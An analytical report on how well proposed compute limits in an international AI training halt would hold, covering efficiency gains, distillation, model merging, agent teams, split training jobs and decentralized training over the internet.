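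A treaty could also copy the submarine-fuel clause and limit the number of chips exempt from inspection. Each government would declare how many chips it was withdrawing, and inspectors would count them at the gate. By the square-root rule, a limit of about 60,000 H100-equivalents per country would hold a fully dedicated programme to 5% of normal speed. Armed forces would want many more chips than that to run their models, and would have to keep any above the limit at sites where foreign inspectors could at least check the cables.

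## Training runs kept just under the compute limit

During a halt, a developer with no exemption and no hidden chips could still improve its models by training each new one with as much compute as the law allows. Even with the limit fixed, better algorithms and data would yield more capability per FLOP. A legal run would match the best existing model after ln F / ln r years, where F is that model's training compute divided by the limit and r is the factor by which efficiency grows each year.

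Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft. If training efficiency keeps improving at its historical rate of threefold a year, a legal run would match Grok 4 after about 5.7 years (ln 500 / ln 3). Legal runs would add to leakage only after that point, when every further gain in efficiency would count.

### How fast efficiency improves

The threefold rate describes pre-training, the main training run, between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates between about three- and fourfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold.

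Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Models within each generation of Meta's LLaMA family share a training recipe, so the paper compares models of different sizes within a generation to estimate how much extra compute alone raises a score. It attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data, and estimates those gains at about sixfold a year. The estimate depends heavily on the generation used, from fourfold with LLaMA 2 to twentyfold with LLaMA 3.1, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

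Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The estimate includes post-training, the further training that follows the main run, but the author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the smallest training run that reached each capability level between 2023 and 2025. The median trend was a 16-fold reduction in compute a year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. The author expects about 20-fold over the following year, with an interval from 2 to 200.

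The table shows how long after a larger model's release a legal run would match it. The last column uses 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the size the largest runs of December 2026 would have if past growth had continued.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the rate | Limit 10^24, matching Grok 4 | Limit 10^25, matching Grok 4 | Limit 10^24, matching 5 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 9.0 years | 5.6 years | 12.3 years |
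| 3× | Historical rate | 5.7 years | 3.6 years | 7.8 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 20× | MIRI's expectation | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 1.6 years | 1.0 year | 2.2 years |

At Epoch AI's best guess, matching Grok 4 under the strictest proposed limit would take less than three years rather than nearly six. The wait would be far shorter under the 10^27 FLOP limits proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues. Even if the frontier stands at 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a run at 10^27 would match it in about 18 months if training efficiency improves threefold a year, or 8 months if it improves tenfold.

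The highest rates probably apply only while a developer is catching up. MIRI's method measures how little compute developers need to reach a capability level that somebody has already reached, often with help from the leader's published methods and model outputs. This comparison suits the years in the table, but it would overstate progress after a legal run passed the frozen frontier.

The measured gains may also depend partly on runs getting larger, which a limit would prevent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the network design it replaced, the LSTM, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and about 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Epoch AI calculates that these results imply gains of only about 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 FLOP, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiments,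 which stopped at 10^18. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) agrees that progress so far has favoured large runs, but adds that a long-lasting limit on compute might lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small runs.

Ho and colleagues also directly estimated how much capability improves at fixed compute. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and they attribute about 0.3 of that to better algorithms and data. Their range for this fixed-compute gain is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the frontier's pace. They convert the scale into the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. By that conversion, task length would triple each year under a fixed compute limit, compared with 7.6-fold annual growth at the frontier.

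These rates allow a rough estimate of the total leakage from legal runs. Suppose the best run is 500 times the limit when a ten-year halt begins, and that compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year. Legal runs would then produce leakage of about 18% over the decade if efficiency kept improving threefold a year, and about 43% if it kept improving tenfold a year. Both figures assume research continues at its old speed, but a halt would probably slow it.

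### What models near the limits can already do

Epoch AI publishes a capability index that combines many benchmarks, along with estimates of training compute for some models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart, differ by about 8 points on the index.

| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
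| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | no estimate | 158 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 score about the same as Grok 4, although each took roughly a hundredth of the compute. The index used to score them has error margins of several points, so their exact order means little. A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, would let any licensed developer train a model comparable to the one from the largest known run of 2025. Such a model can complete tasks that take a person nearly two hours, according to the conversion in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

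The low-compute models caught up much sooner than the formula predicts. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, an 86-fold reduction should take nearly two years, but Kimi K2.5 appeared less than seven months after Grok 4. This is partly because Grok 4 is a poor comparison. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judges it probably inefficient for its size, and the figure for its compute is speculative. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison, and Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it five months later with about an eleventh of its compute. The developers of low-compute models may also have tuned them to do well on benchmarks.

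Between May and December 2025, DeepSeek raised its score by 4 points with almost no change in compute. The frontier was rising by about 6 points in the same length of time. Some of DeepSeek's gain may have come from imitating stronger models, which would stop improving during a halt.

All of these runs used at least four times the MIRI limit. Efficiency gains of tenfold a year would make up a fourfold shortfall in about seven months, and gains of threefold a year would take about 15 months. A run at 10^24 FLOP should therefore be able to match DeepSeek-V3.2 between mid-2026 and spring 2027, but it would still be well behind the leading models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 42 on the separate index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), and *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 60 on the same index.

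### Compute that the limits leave out

A limit on training compute works best when most of a model's ability comes from one large training run, but developers now get much of that ability in other ways. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed in spring 2024, and that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Developers train these models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, and the models then run for longer on each answer.

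Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A limit that counted only pre-training would not cover fine-tuning at all, and counting both would barely raise a run's total.

The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. It counts low-precision operations in full, so a developer could not use them to fit in more training. The limit is far tighter for large models than for small ones. One per cent of DeepSeek-R1's training compute is 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within the limit, while 1% of Grok 4's is 5 × 10^24, fifty times the limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them already public. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using those models but feasible to stop large modifications.

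European law is looser. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For DeepSeek-R1 that would be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 13 times the MIRI limit. A company that exceeds the threshold takes on legal duties such as documentation, but it may still go ahead. Such a rule would cover substantial retraining but miss most fine-tuning and much reinforcement learning.

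Distillation is harder to limit by FLOP. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to a smaller model. Training a 32-billion-weight model on that text once takes roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the MIRI draft's approval threshold. The resulting model scored 62% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, against 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Distilled models are usually somewhat weaker than their teachers, so distillation can bring followers close to the frozen frontier but is a poor way to pass it.

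The MIRI draft also leaves out the compute a teacher model uses to generate training examples. It defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's weights, which generating examples does not do. The EU's AI Act does count synthetic data generation towards a model's total compute.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute threshold creates any duty for running a finished model, although the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues would cap computing speed. Using more computing to run a model seems to improve its scores on general benchmarks modestly. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computing on each answer, score 0.5 to 1.5 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the standard versions. That is less than half of what DeepSeek gained in six months from better training. The effect could be larger on hard research problems, where a model can try many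 approaches and check the results.

Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that dangerous amounts of this extra computing might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That monitoring would offer no protection if a small cluster were enough. A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

### Splitting one run into several jobs

A developer could also try to stay under the limit by presenting a large run as several smaller ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting up a bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule, and describe three forms it could take. A developer might run the parts one after another, with each job continuing from the last one's weights. It might also run them at the same time in different accounts that exchange updates, or disguise the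 training as another kind of workload.

Under one proposal, cloud companies would check whether each job's total operations, speed and traffic between machines exceed set thresholds. A job that exceeds all three would count as training, and one that exceeds one or two would count as possible training. The companies would then add up a customer's suspicious jobs over time, combine parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data, and refer the customer for inspection if the total is too high. Disguising a job doesn't help much, because fake activity can only add to its compute and traffic.

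The conclusion that detection is likely feasible depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training.
- These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar data without reading the customer's code.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They may share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- A developer will want to finish a new frontier model within about 18 months.

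The first three are plausible for runs of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold that Seferis and Fist had in mind. They are less plausible under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a thousand H100s could reach it in about 12 days and dozens of smaller cloud companies could host the job. Seferis and Fist suggest looking for component jobs a hundred times smaller than the reporting threshold. With a limit of 10^24, that would mean examining jobs of 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can finish in a week. Customer checks would also have to be better than those in the chip trade, where front companies have repeatedly hidden the real buyer.

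The last assumption would not suit a halt well. Seferis and Fist regard a run that takes three years or more as "effectively safe" because the frontier will have moved on by then. During a halt the frontier would not advance, so a developer would lose much less by training slowly. About 5,000 H100-equivalents training with 8-bit numbers could repeat Grok 4's training in three years, so a monitoring system would need to add up the compute used by jobs over at least that long.

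Seferis and Fist did not test their method on real frontier workloads, and the public datasets of cloud jobs are not representative of them. They concede that the method fails in one case, when developers train the parts almost independently and merge them afterwards. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would have more information than cloud companies, because a developer must submit its code and data before any run above 10^22 FLOP. The inspectors could see whether a job started from weights that another job had produced.

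### Where to set the limit

MIRI argues for a low limit partly because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. According to its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, forecasts based on past runs cannot settle this because they assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. Existing models may also be close to dangerous abilities, since developers already say they cannot rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard.

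The delay before any treaty takes effect is another reason for a low limit. MIRI imagines one to two years, during which models trained with 10^24 FLOP would keep improving. Each tenfold reduction in the limit helps make up for this by adding about two years before legal runs reach the frozen frontier if training efficiency triples each year, or one year if it grows tenfold.

The main objection is that a limit of 10^24 FLOP would ban ordinary work. MIRI estimates that such a run costs around a million dollars, which is within reach of start-ups, universities and many companies with no interest in superintelligence. The EU's AI Act imposes its duties for the riskiest models from 10^25 FLOP and California's frontier law starts at 10^26, and neither law bans anything at those levels. Models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 are widely used and haven't caused a catastrophe, so a critic can reasonably ask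 why making another one should be illegal.

MIRI accepts that too low a limit "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". Its draft allows some exceptions, and people could keep using existing models that are better than any they could legally train. These concessions protect most users but do less for developers, who could no longer build their own general-purpose models and would depend on those the leading companies had made before the halt.

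A higher limit would be easier to monitor. MIRI grants that a run with 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one with 1,000, but it gives this little weight. However, even with a higher limit, a regulator would soon have many models to oversee if the limit stayed fixed. Epoch AI has identified 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP. In a separate projection, it expects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030 if trends continue.

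Much of the dispute is about what a halt is for. MIRI says its main aim is to prevent superintelligence, and that the danger level is probably above today's best models. Someone who shared that aim but was more confident about how far above could accept a higher limit. Preventing job losses would require a limit low enough that no new model surpassed the existing ones.

### Lowering the limit over time

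A compute limit would have to fall as fast as efficiency rises to hold capability constant. If efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 after 4.2 years. If it rose tenfold each year, the limit would have to fall that far in two years. A single H100 could complete a 10^22 FLOP run in about four months. The permitted size of unmonitored clusters would have to shrink too, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year at the slower rate. Barnett expects regulation through compute to become infeasible at some point if efficiency keeps rising, for example when one consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model.

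Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that finding hidden sites would be the first part of enforcement to become intractable. Inspectors could still control declared data centres, because they monitor each chip there, and could still track new chips from the factory. Enforcement would also cost more as more people became capable of a violation.

The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the approval of the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Regular evaluations of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would show whether those models were becoming more capable. Governments would need to agree in advance on how to interpret those evaluations, because each reduction would outlaw previously legal work, and a country whose developers relied on that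 work would have a reason to block the reduction.

Slower research would reduce the need for repeated cuts to the compute limit. The draft's list of approved techniques would also help, because new methods would not automatically make legal models better. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

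## Building a stronger model out of many small ones

A compute limit applies to each model separately, so a developer who may lawfully train ten models might try to combine them into one that no permitted run could have produced. Researchers have published several ways to combine models. Developers can train one model on another's answers, average the weights of several models, join separately trained parts, or have several models work on a task as a team. These techniques could help weaker developers reach the frozen frontier, or produce something better than any model that existed when the halt began. The evidence that they help developers catch up is much stronger.

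### What a student learns from its teacher

In distillation, a "teacher" model estimates how likely each possible next word is, and the developer trains a "student" model to match those estimates. The estimates carry more information than the text alone, so the student learns more from each page.

Researchers at Apple and Oxford worked out when this saves compute. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. They then fitted a formula for the student's error L, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. In simplified form:

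$$L_{student} = L_{teacher} + \text{shortfall in imitation}$$

The shortfall shrinks as the student grows and trains on more text, so by this formula a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher. In practice, a few students did slightly better than their weak teachers. Very strong teachers could produce worse students than moderate ones, because small students could not imitate them well.

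If a good teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training does at least as well. A developer who must also train the teacher, and wants only one student, always gets a better model by using all the compute for ordinary training. Two permitted runs, one for a teacher and one for its student, therefore produce a weaker model than a single run with their combined compute. Distillation is useful when someone else has already trained the teacher, and on the first day of a halt everyone would have the frozen models to use as teachers.

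*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026) tested whether weak models can help train a stronger one. The student model had 1.7 billion weights and was trained on 50 billion tokens. A teacher less than half the student's size, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's average score on 15 tests by 1.3%. A teacher with the same size and training as the student raised it by 1.5%.

These gains look smaller once the teacher's compute is counted. When Lu and Liu trained ordinary models for comparison, doubling the training text for a 1.7-billion-weight model raised its average accuracy from about 40.1% to 41.9%, a relative gain of roughly 4.5%. Spending the extra compute on an identical teacher instead produced a third of that gain. Using a stronger teacher soon stopped improving the results. With 300 billion tokens of training, a teacher the same size as the student produced a gain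 of 4.3%, while one nearly five times as large produced only 2.8%.

### Copying the leaders

American companies reported large-scale distillation by Chinese developers in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, over about six weeks, to operators linked to Alibaba. By September its count had reached nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns, including 151 million linked to Alibaba, according to Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* ("Anthropic describes in detail cyber-espionage campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek") (2026). These are accusations by a competitor, based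 on traffic that only Anthropic can see.

Sixteen million exchanges of 250 tokens each, about a paragraph or two, would supply the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks a student model needs.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes distillation as the core of six Chinese developers' strategy and says that it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost. The advisory is careless about dates, however. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

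Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and that Chinese laboratories had made genuine innovations of their own. The DeepSeek figures partly support this. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude at just over 150,000. Those exchanges would have had to average about 27,000 tokens each to total 4 billion. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other companies' models, but copying Claude probably explains little of its progress.

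SCSP also compares the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capability index. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and widened to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. SCSP warns that such convergence does not prove that distillation was the cause.

The Chinese models came close to the American ones in these comparisons but did not pass them. The remaining 5 points equal about five months of progress at the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the leaders stopped, followers could close most of that gap by continuing to distill the frozen models.

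### Students that beat their teachers

In several 2026 experiments, student models did better than their teachers. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, trained small models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. The student attempted each task itself, and the teacher's estimates corrected its choices along the way. On the household chores, a small model from Google's Gemma family began with a 16.5% success rate, compared with 68.9% for its 31-billion-weight teacher. The student's success rate rose to 82.8% during training and then fell to 73.7%.

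Zhong and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to two effects. The teacher quickly corrected the student's weakest decisions, so for a while the student combined those corrections with its own strengths. The student then learned to imitate the teacher even where its own choices had been better, and lost some of its gains. When the researchers changed the training to protect choices that had led to success, students finished up to 20 points above their teachers.

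Other work found smaller margins in mathematics and related tests. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-weight student averaged 76.1% across six tasks, against 73.8% for its 30-billion-weight teacher. *Dr. OPD* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-weight student had a higher average maths score than its 4-billion-weight teacher. Its method checks whether the student's answer was right before deciding which of the teacher's corrections to follow.

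In both the protective version of the household training and *Dr. OPD*, the student learns from the outcome of each attempt as well as from the teacher. This makes both methods partly reinforcement learning, and they work best where a computer can check the result. The teachers were open models far below the frontier, and the tests were narrow. A student would add to leakage only if it surpassed the best frozen model, and these experiments don't show whether the method still works when the teacher is that strong.

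### Averaging weights

The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights, which takes almost no compute. It works if the models began as copies of the same one and have changed little since. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) averaged a model with 7 billion weights and three copies of it that had been trained further on maths, code or educational text. The merged model scored 39.6 across 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the original and 42.5 for the maths model.

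Averaging separately trained copies of a model works less well as the copies receive more training. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started from a model that scored 31.3 and trained separate copies on maths, code, tool use and safety. Averaging the copies gave a score of 36.9 after light training, but after long training the averaged model scored 6.5 and could hardly do anything. Someone trying to get around a compute limit would want to merge heavily trained models, which is the case where averaging fails. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes such failures to destructive interference between the merged models and describes routing as a direct remedy.

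### Joining separately trained modules

A routed model, or mixture of experts, contains several blocks side by side, and a small component called the router decides which blocks process each word. Developers normally train all the blocks together, but researchers have found that they can also train them separately and join them later.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) copied Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model and trained the copies separately on maths, code and Wikipedia. It then put the copies' main processing blocks side by side, kept the original model as a generalist, averaged the remaining weights, and briefly trained the result together. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), removes the need for joint training. Each contributor trains a new module beside a frozen copy of one public model, so all the modules learn to work with the same model.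 Without this pairing, the combined score fell from 46.7 to 38.8. Morrison and colleagues extended the approach to post-training, including reinforcement learning.

Each row of the table compares a combined model with a single model trained on all the subjects together. The rows use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Experiment | Joined modules | Single model trained together | Training compute of the single model |
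|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues, four modules | 47.9 | 47.3 | About 9% more |
| Shi and colleagues, four modules | 47.8 | 46.3 | Equal |
| The same four modules | 47.8 | 51.5 | Double |
| Shi and colleagues, three modules on a stronger base | 52.8 | 49.8 | Equal |
| Morrison and colleagues, five modules | 49.1 | 50.5 | Not matched |

Joining modules therefore performs about as well as one ordinary run with the same total compute, and sometimes slightly better. This could weaken a compute limit, because a group of developers could combine the results of separate runs, each of them legal, and lose little compared with a single large run. Part of the advantage depends on extra compute during use, though. The three-module model in the table needs 2.5 times as much compute as its rival each time someone uses it.

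The gains also level off. With eight modules available, FlexOlmo's score on a general knowledge test rose until four of them worked on each word, then stayed flat. In the work by Morrison and colleagues, scores improved mostly in the subjects they had added. Maths rose from 23.6 to 56.2 and code from 11.8 to 49.9, but general reasoning rose only from 29.8 to 30.8, and conversation fell from 48.9 to 38.7. FlexOlmo did improve on general reasoning tests, so whether gains spread beyond the added subjects may depend on the training data.

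All these methods need a common starting model, which restricts how far the modules could exceed a limit. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors counted each module separately, developers could double the compute of the largest legal base model by adding ten modules at the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. With training efficiency improving threefold a year, a legal model would then match Grok 4 after about 5 years of a halt instead of 5.7. Matching Grok 4's compute through modules alone would take about 5,000 of them, and these experiments joined at most eight.

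Developers could instead add modules to the best open-weight model. Ten modules of 10^23 FLOP each would add about a quarter to the compute that DeepSeek used for V3.2. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained on about 27% more text than their base model had seen, and FlexOlmo's eight modules added 40%. A group could therefore plausibly improve an open model in subjects where it was weak. Passing the best closed models this way would be much harder, because outsiders don't have their weights and because existing models are already better at maths and code than the base models in these experiments were.

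### Teams of models

Several models can also divide up a task and exchange messages without any change to their weights. Anything a team of frozen-frontier models could do that a single one couldn't would be progress beyond the frontier. The effective-compute formula for leakage would not capture that progress, because no training would have taken place.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of models with single models in 260 set-ups, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and the same computing budget per task for both. The best team did 81% better than a single model on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, teams did 39% to 70% worse. Teams generally stopped helping once a single model could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. Errors multiplied about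 17-fold in teams whose members worked independently, and about fourfold in teams with a coordinator that checked the work.

Large teams have diminishing returns too. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams of AI agents that build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, and beyond that coordination used more tokens than the extra agents saved.

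These results may understate what teams could add during a halt. Kim and colleagues held the budget fixed, but a company with a large data centre could give a team far more computing power than it would give one model. They also tested models from 2025. Better models may coordinate better, although Kim and colleagues cite work in which teams helped less as the models improved. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues that once models are good enough, further gains on long tasks depend increasingly on the system around them, such as tools and rules for coordination. Developers could keep improving these during a halt on training.

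### Counting all the parts together

Regulators could respond by adding up the compute of every model that contributed to a new one. For distillation, Busbridge and colleagues give a formula for the total cost that could serve as a starting point:

$$\text{Total} = \text{student's training} + a \times \text{teacher's answers} + b \times \text{teacher's training}$$

The factors a and b lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the teacher's work counts, which can decide whether a student is legal. Suppose the 32-billion-weight student in Epoch AI's example, which needs about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, had a teacher ten times larger. Producing the teacher's estimates for the 4 billion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP more, bringing the total to only a third of the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval. If the teacher were DeepSeek-R1 and all of its training counted as well, the total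 would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the legal limit. Every student of R1 would then be illegal, including a small one that a university trained as an exercise. Regulators could divide the teacher's compute among its students, but each share would shrink towards zero as the number of students grew.

The sum is easier to define for joined modules, because it is the base model plus every module, but violations would be harder to find. FlexOlmo scored only about a point lower when Shi and colleagues skipped all training after the merger, so someone could assemble the forbidden model on a small computer from parts that were each legal. Seferis and Fist's method for detecting split runs fails in this case. The MIRI draft's code checks would miss any module below 10^22 FLOP, and a hundred of those could add up to almost 10^24 FLOP. The rule would also have to specify who broke the law if strangers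 had published the modules and someone else had joined them.

Total training compute is also a poor guide to what a combination of models can do. Five hundred separate runs at 10^24 FLOP add up to Grok 4's training compute, but averaging heavily trained models can produce a model worse than any of them. For teams of models, the total can instead understate what they can do. A thousand copies of one frozen-frontier model would add nothing to the total, since they share the same training, while the total for a hospital program that consulted three small models would include all three.

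## Training spread across many small sites

Developers could also pool many small clusters to train a single model over the internet. The MIRI draft already forbids this, because it counts any chips that work together over a network as one cluster. Enforcement would be harder, because each site could have 16 or fewer H100-equivalents, too few to require registration by itself. The draft also treats machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that few buildings other than data centres have faster connections, and that developers considered ordinary connections too slow for training. New methods have made it doubtful that they are too slow.

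### Why training needs fast links

During pre-training, each chip processes part of a batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results so that they all start the next batch with the same weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that this happens several times a second.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what would happen if sites tried this over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and its training took about 235,000 updates. Sending one update and receiving the combined result, at 32 bits per weight, would take:

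$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^{9} \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^{6} \text{ bits per second}} \approx 7 \times 10^{5} \text{ seconds} \approx 8 \text{ days}$$

The whole run would take about 5,000 years. Data centres avoid the problem with links thousands of times faster.

### Training apart and combining occasionally

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe how it works. Every site starts with the same weights, θ_start, and trains on its own share of the data for H steps without contacting the others. If site m ends with weights θ_m, the M sites then calculate their average change:

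$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} (\theta_{start} - \theta_m)$$

They use Δ to update the shared weights and start the next round from the result. Each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds, which produces much better models than plain averaging. In the experiments by Morrison and colleagues, averaging failed after copies had trained apart for a long time, but DiLoCo sites combine their work before they drift that far. In the original DiLoCo experiments, sites trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut traffic by up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

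Compression reduces the traffic further. Sites can round the numbers they send, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds. DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo (2025) rounds the numbers to 4 bits, exchanges one part of the model at a time, and lets sites keep training while the data travels. According to Anthropic co-founder Clark in *Import AI 398*, models with 35 million to 4 billion weights performed about as well as with the original method while using roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. Clark pointed out that much AI policy relies on monitoring large data centres, and that distributed training undermines this.

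Another method splits the model so that each site holds only some of the layers. Sites with little memory can then take part, but they must pass intermediate results to each other at every step. Pluralis Research trained a model with 8 billion weights this way and compressed those results up to 100-fold.

### What each extra site costs

Sites that train on different data pull the model in different directions, and the combined update is worse than one that all the chips had calculated together. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss as the price of the method's savings in communication. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same, the penalty for N sites is:

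$$\text{penalty} = 1.5^{\log_8 N} \approx N^{0.195}$$

A network of 10,000 sites would then need six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

The penalty may be smaller for large models, because copies of a large model drift apart less. Douillard and colleagues found no clear penalty when training models of up to 9 billion weights across eight groups of chips. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. These tests used only a few sites, all with good connections, so they are weak evidence about training across hundreds of sites.

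Spreading training across many small sites is more relevant to a state that hides medium-sized data centres. The secret project in the AI Futures Project's model would need roughly 20 to 60 sites to keep each one below 10 megawatts. By Epoch AI's figures, dividing a training run among that many sites would cut its effective compute by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2. Under the square-root rule, the project would then need 19 to 21 years, instead of 14, to make one year of normal progress. The real delay would probably be shorter, because a single site could run most experiments without penalty.

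### The record so far

No training run distributed over the internet has come close to the frontier. The table lists the main pre-training runs. Where developers gave no compute figure, the table uses the standard estimate of six operations per weight per training token. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Model and developer | Date | Weights | Training text | FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
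| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| Orion-100B, Macrocosmos | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens | 7 × 10^20 | none given |

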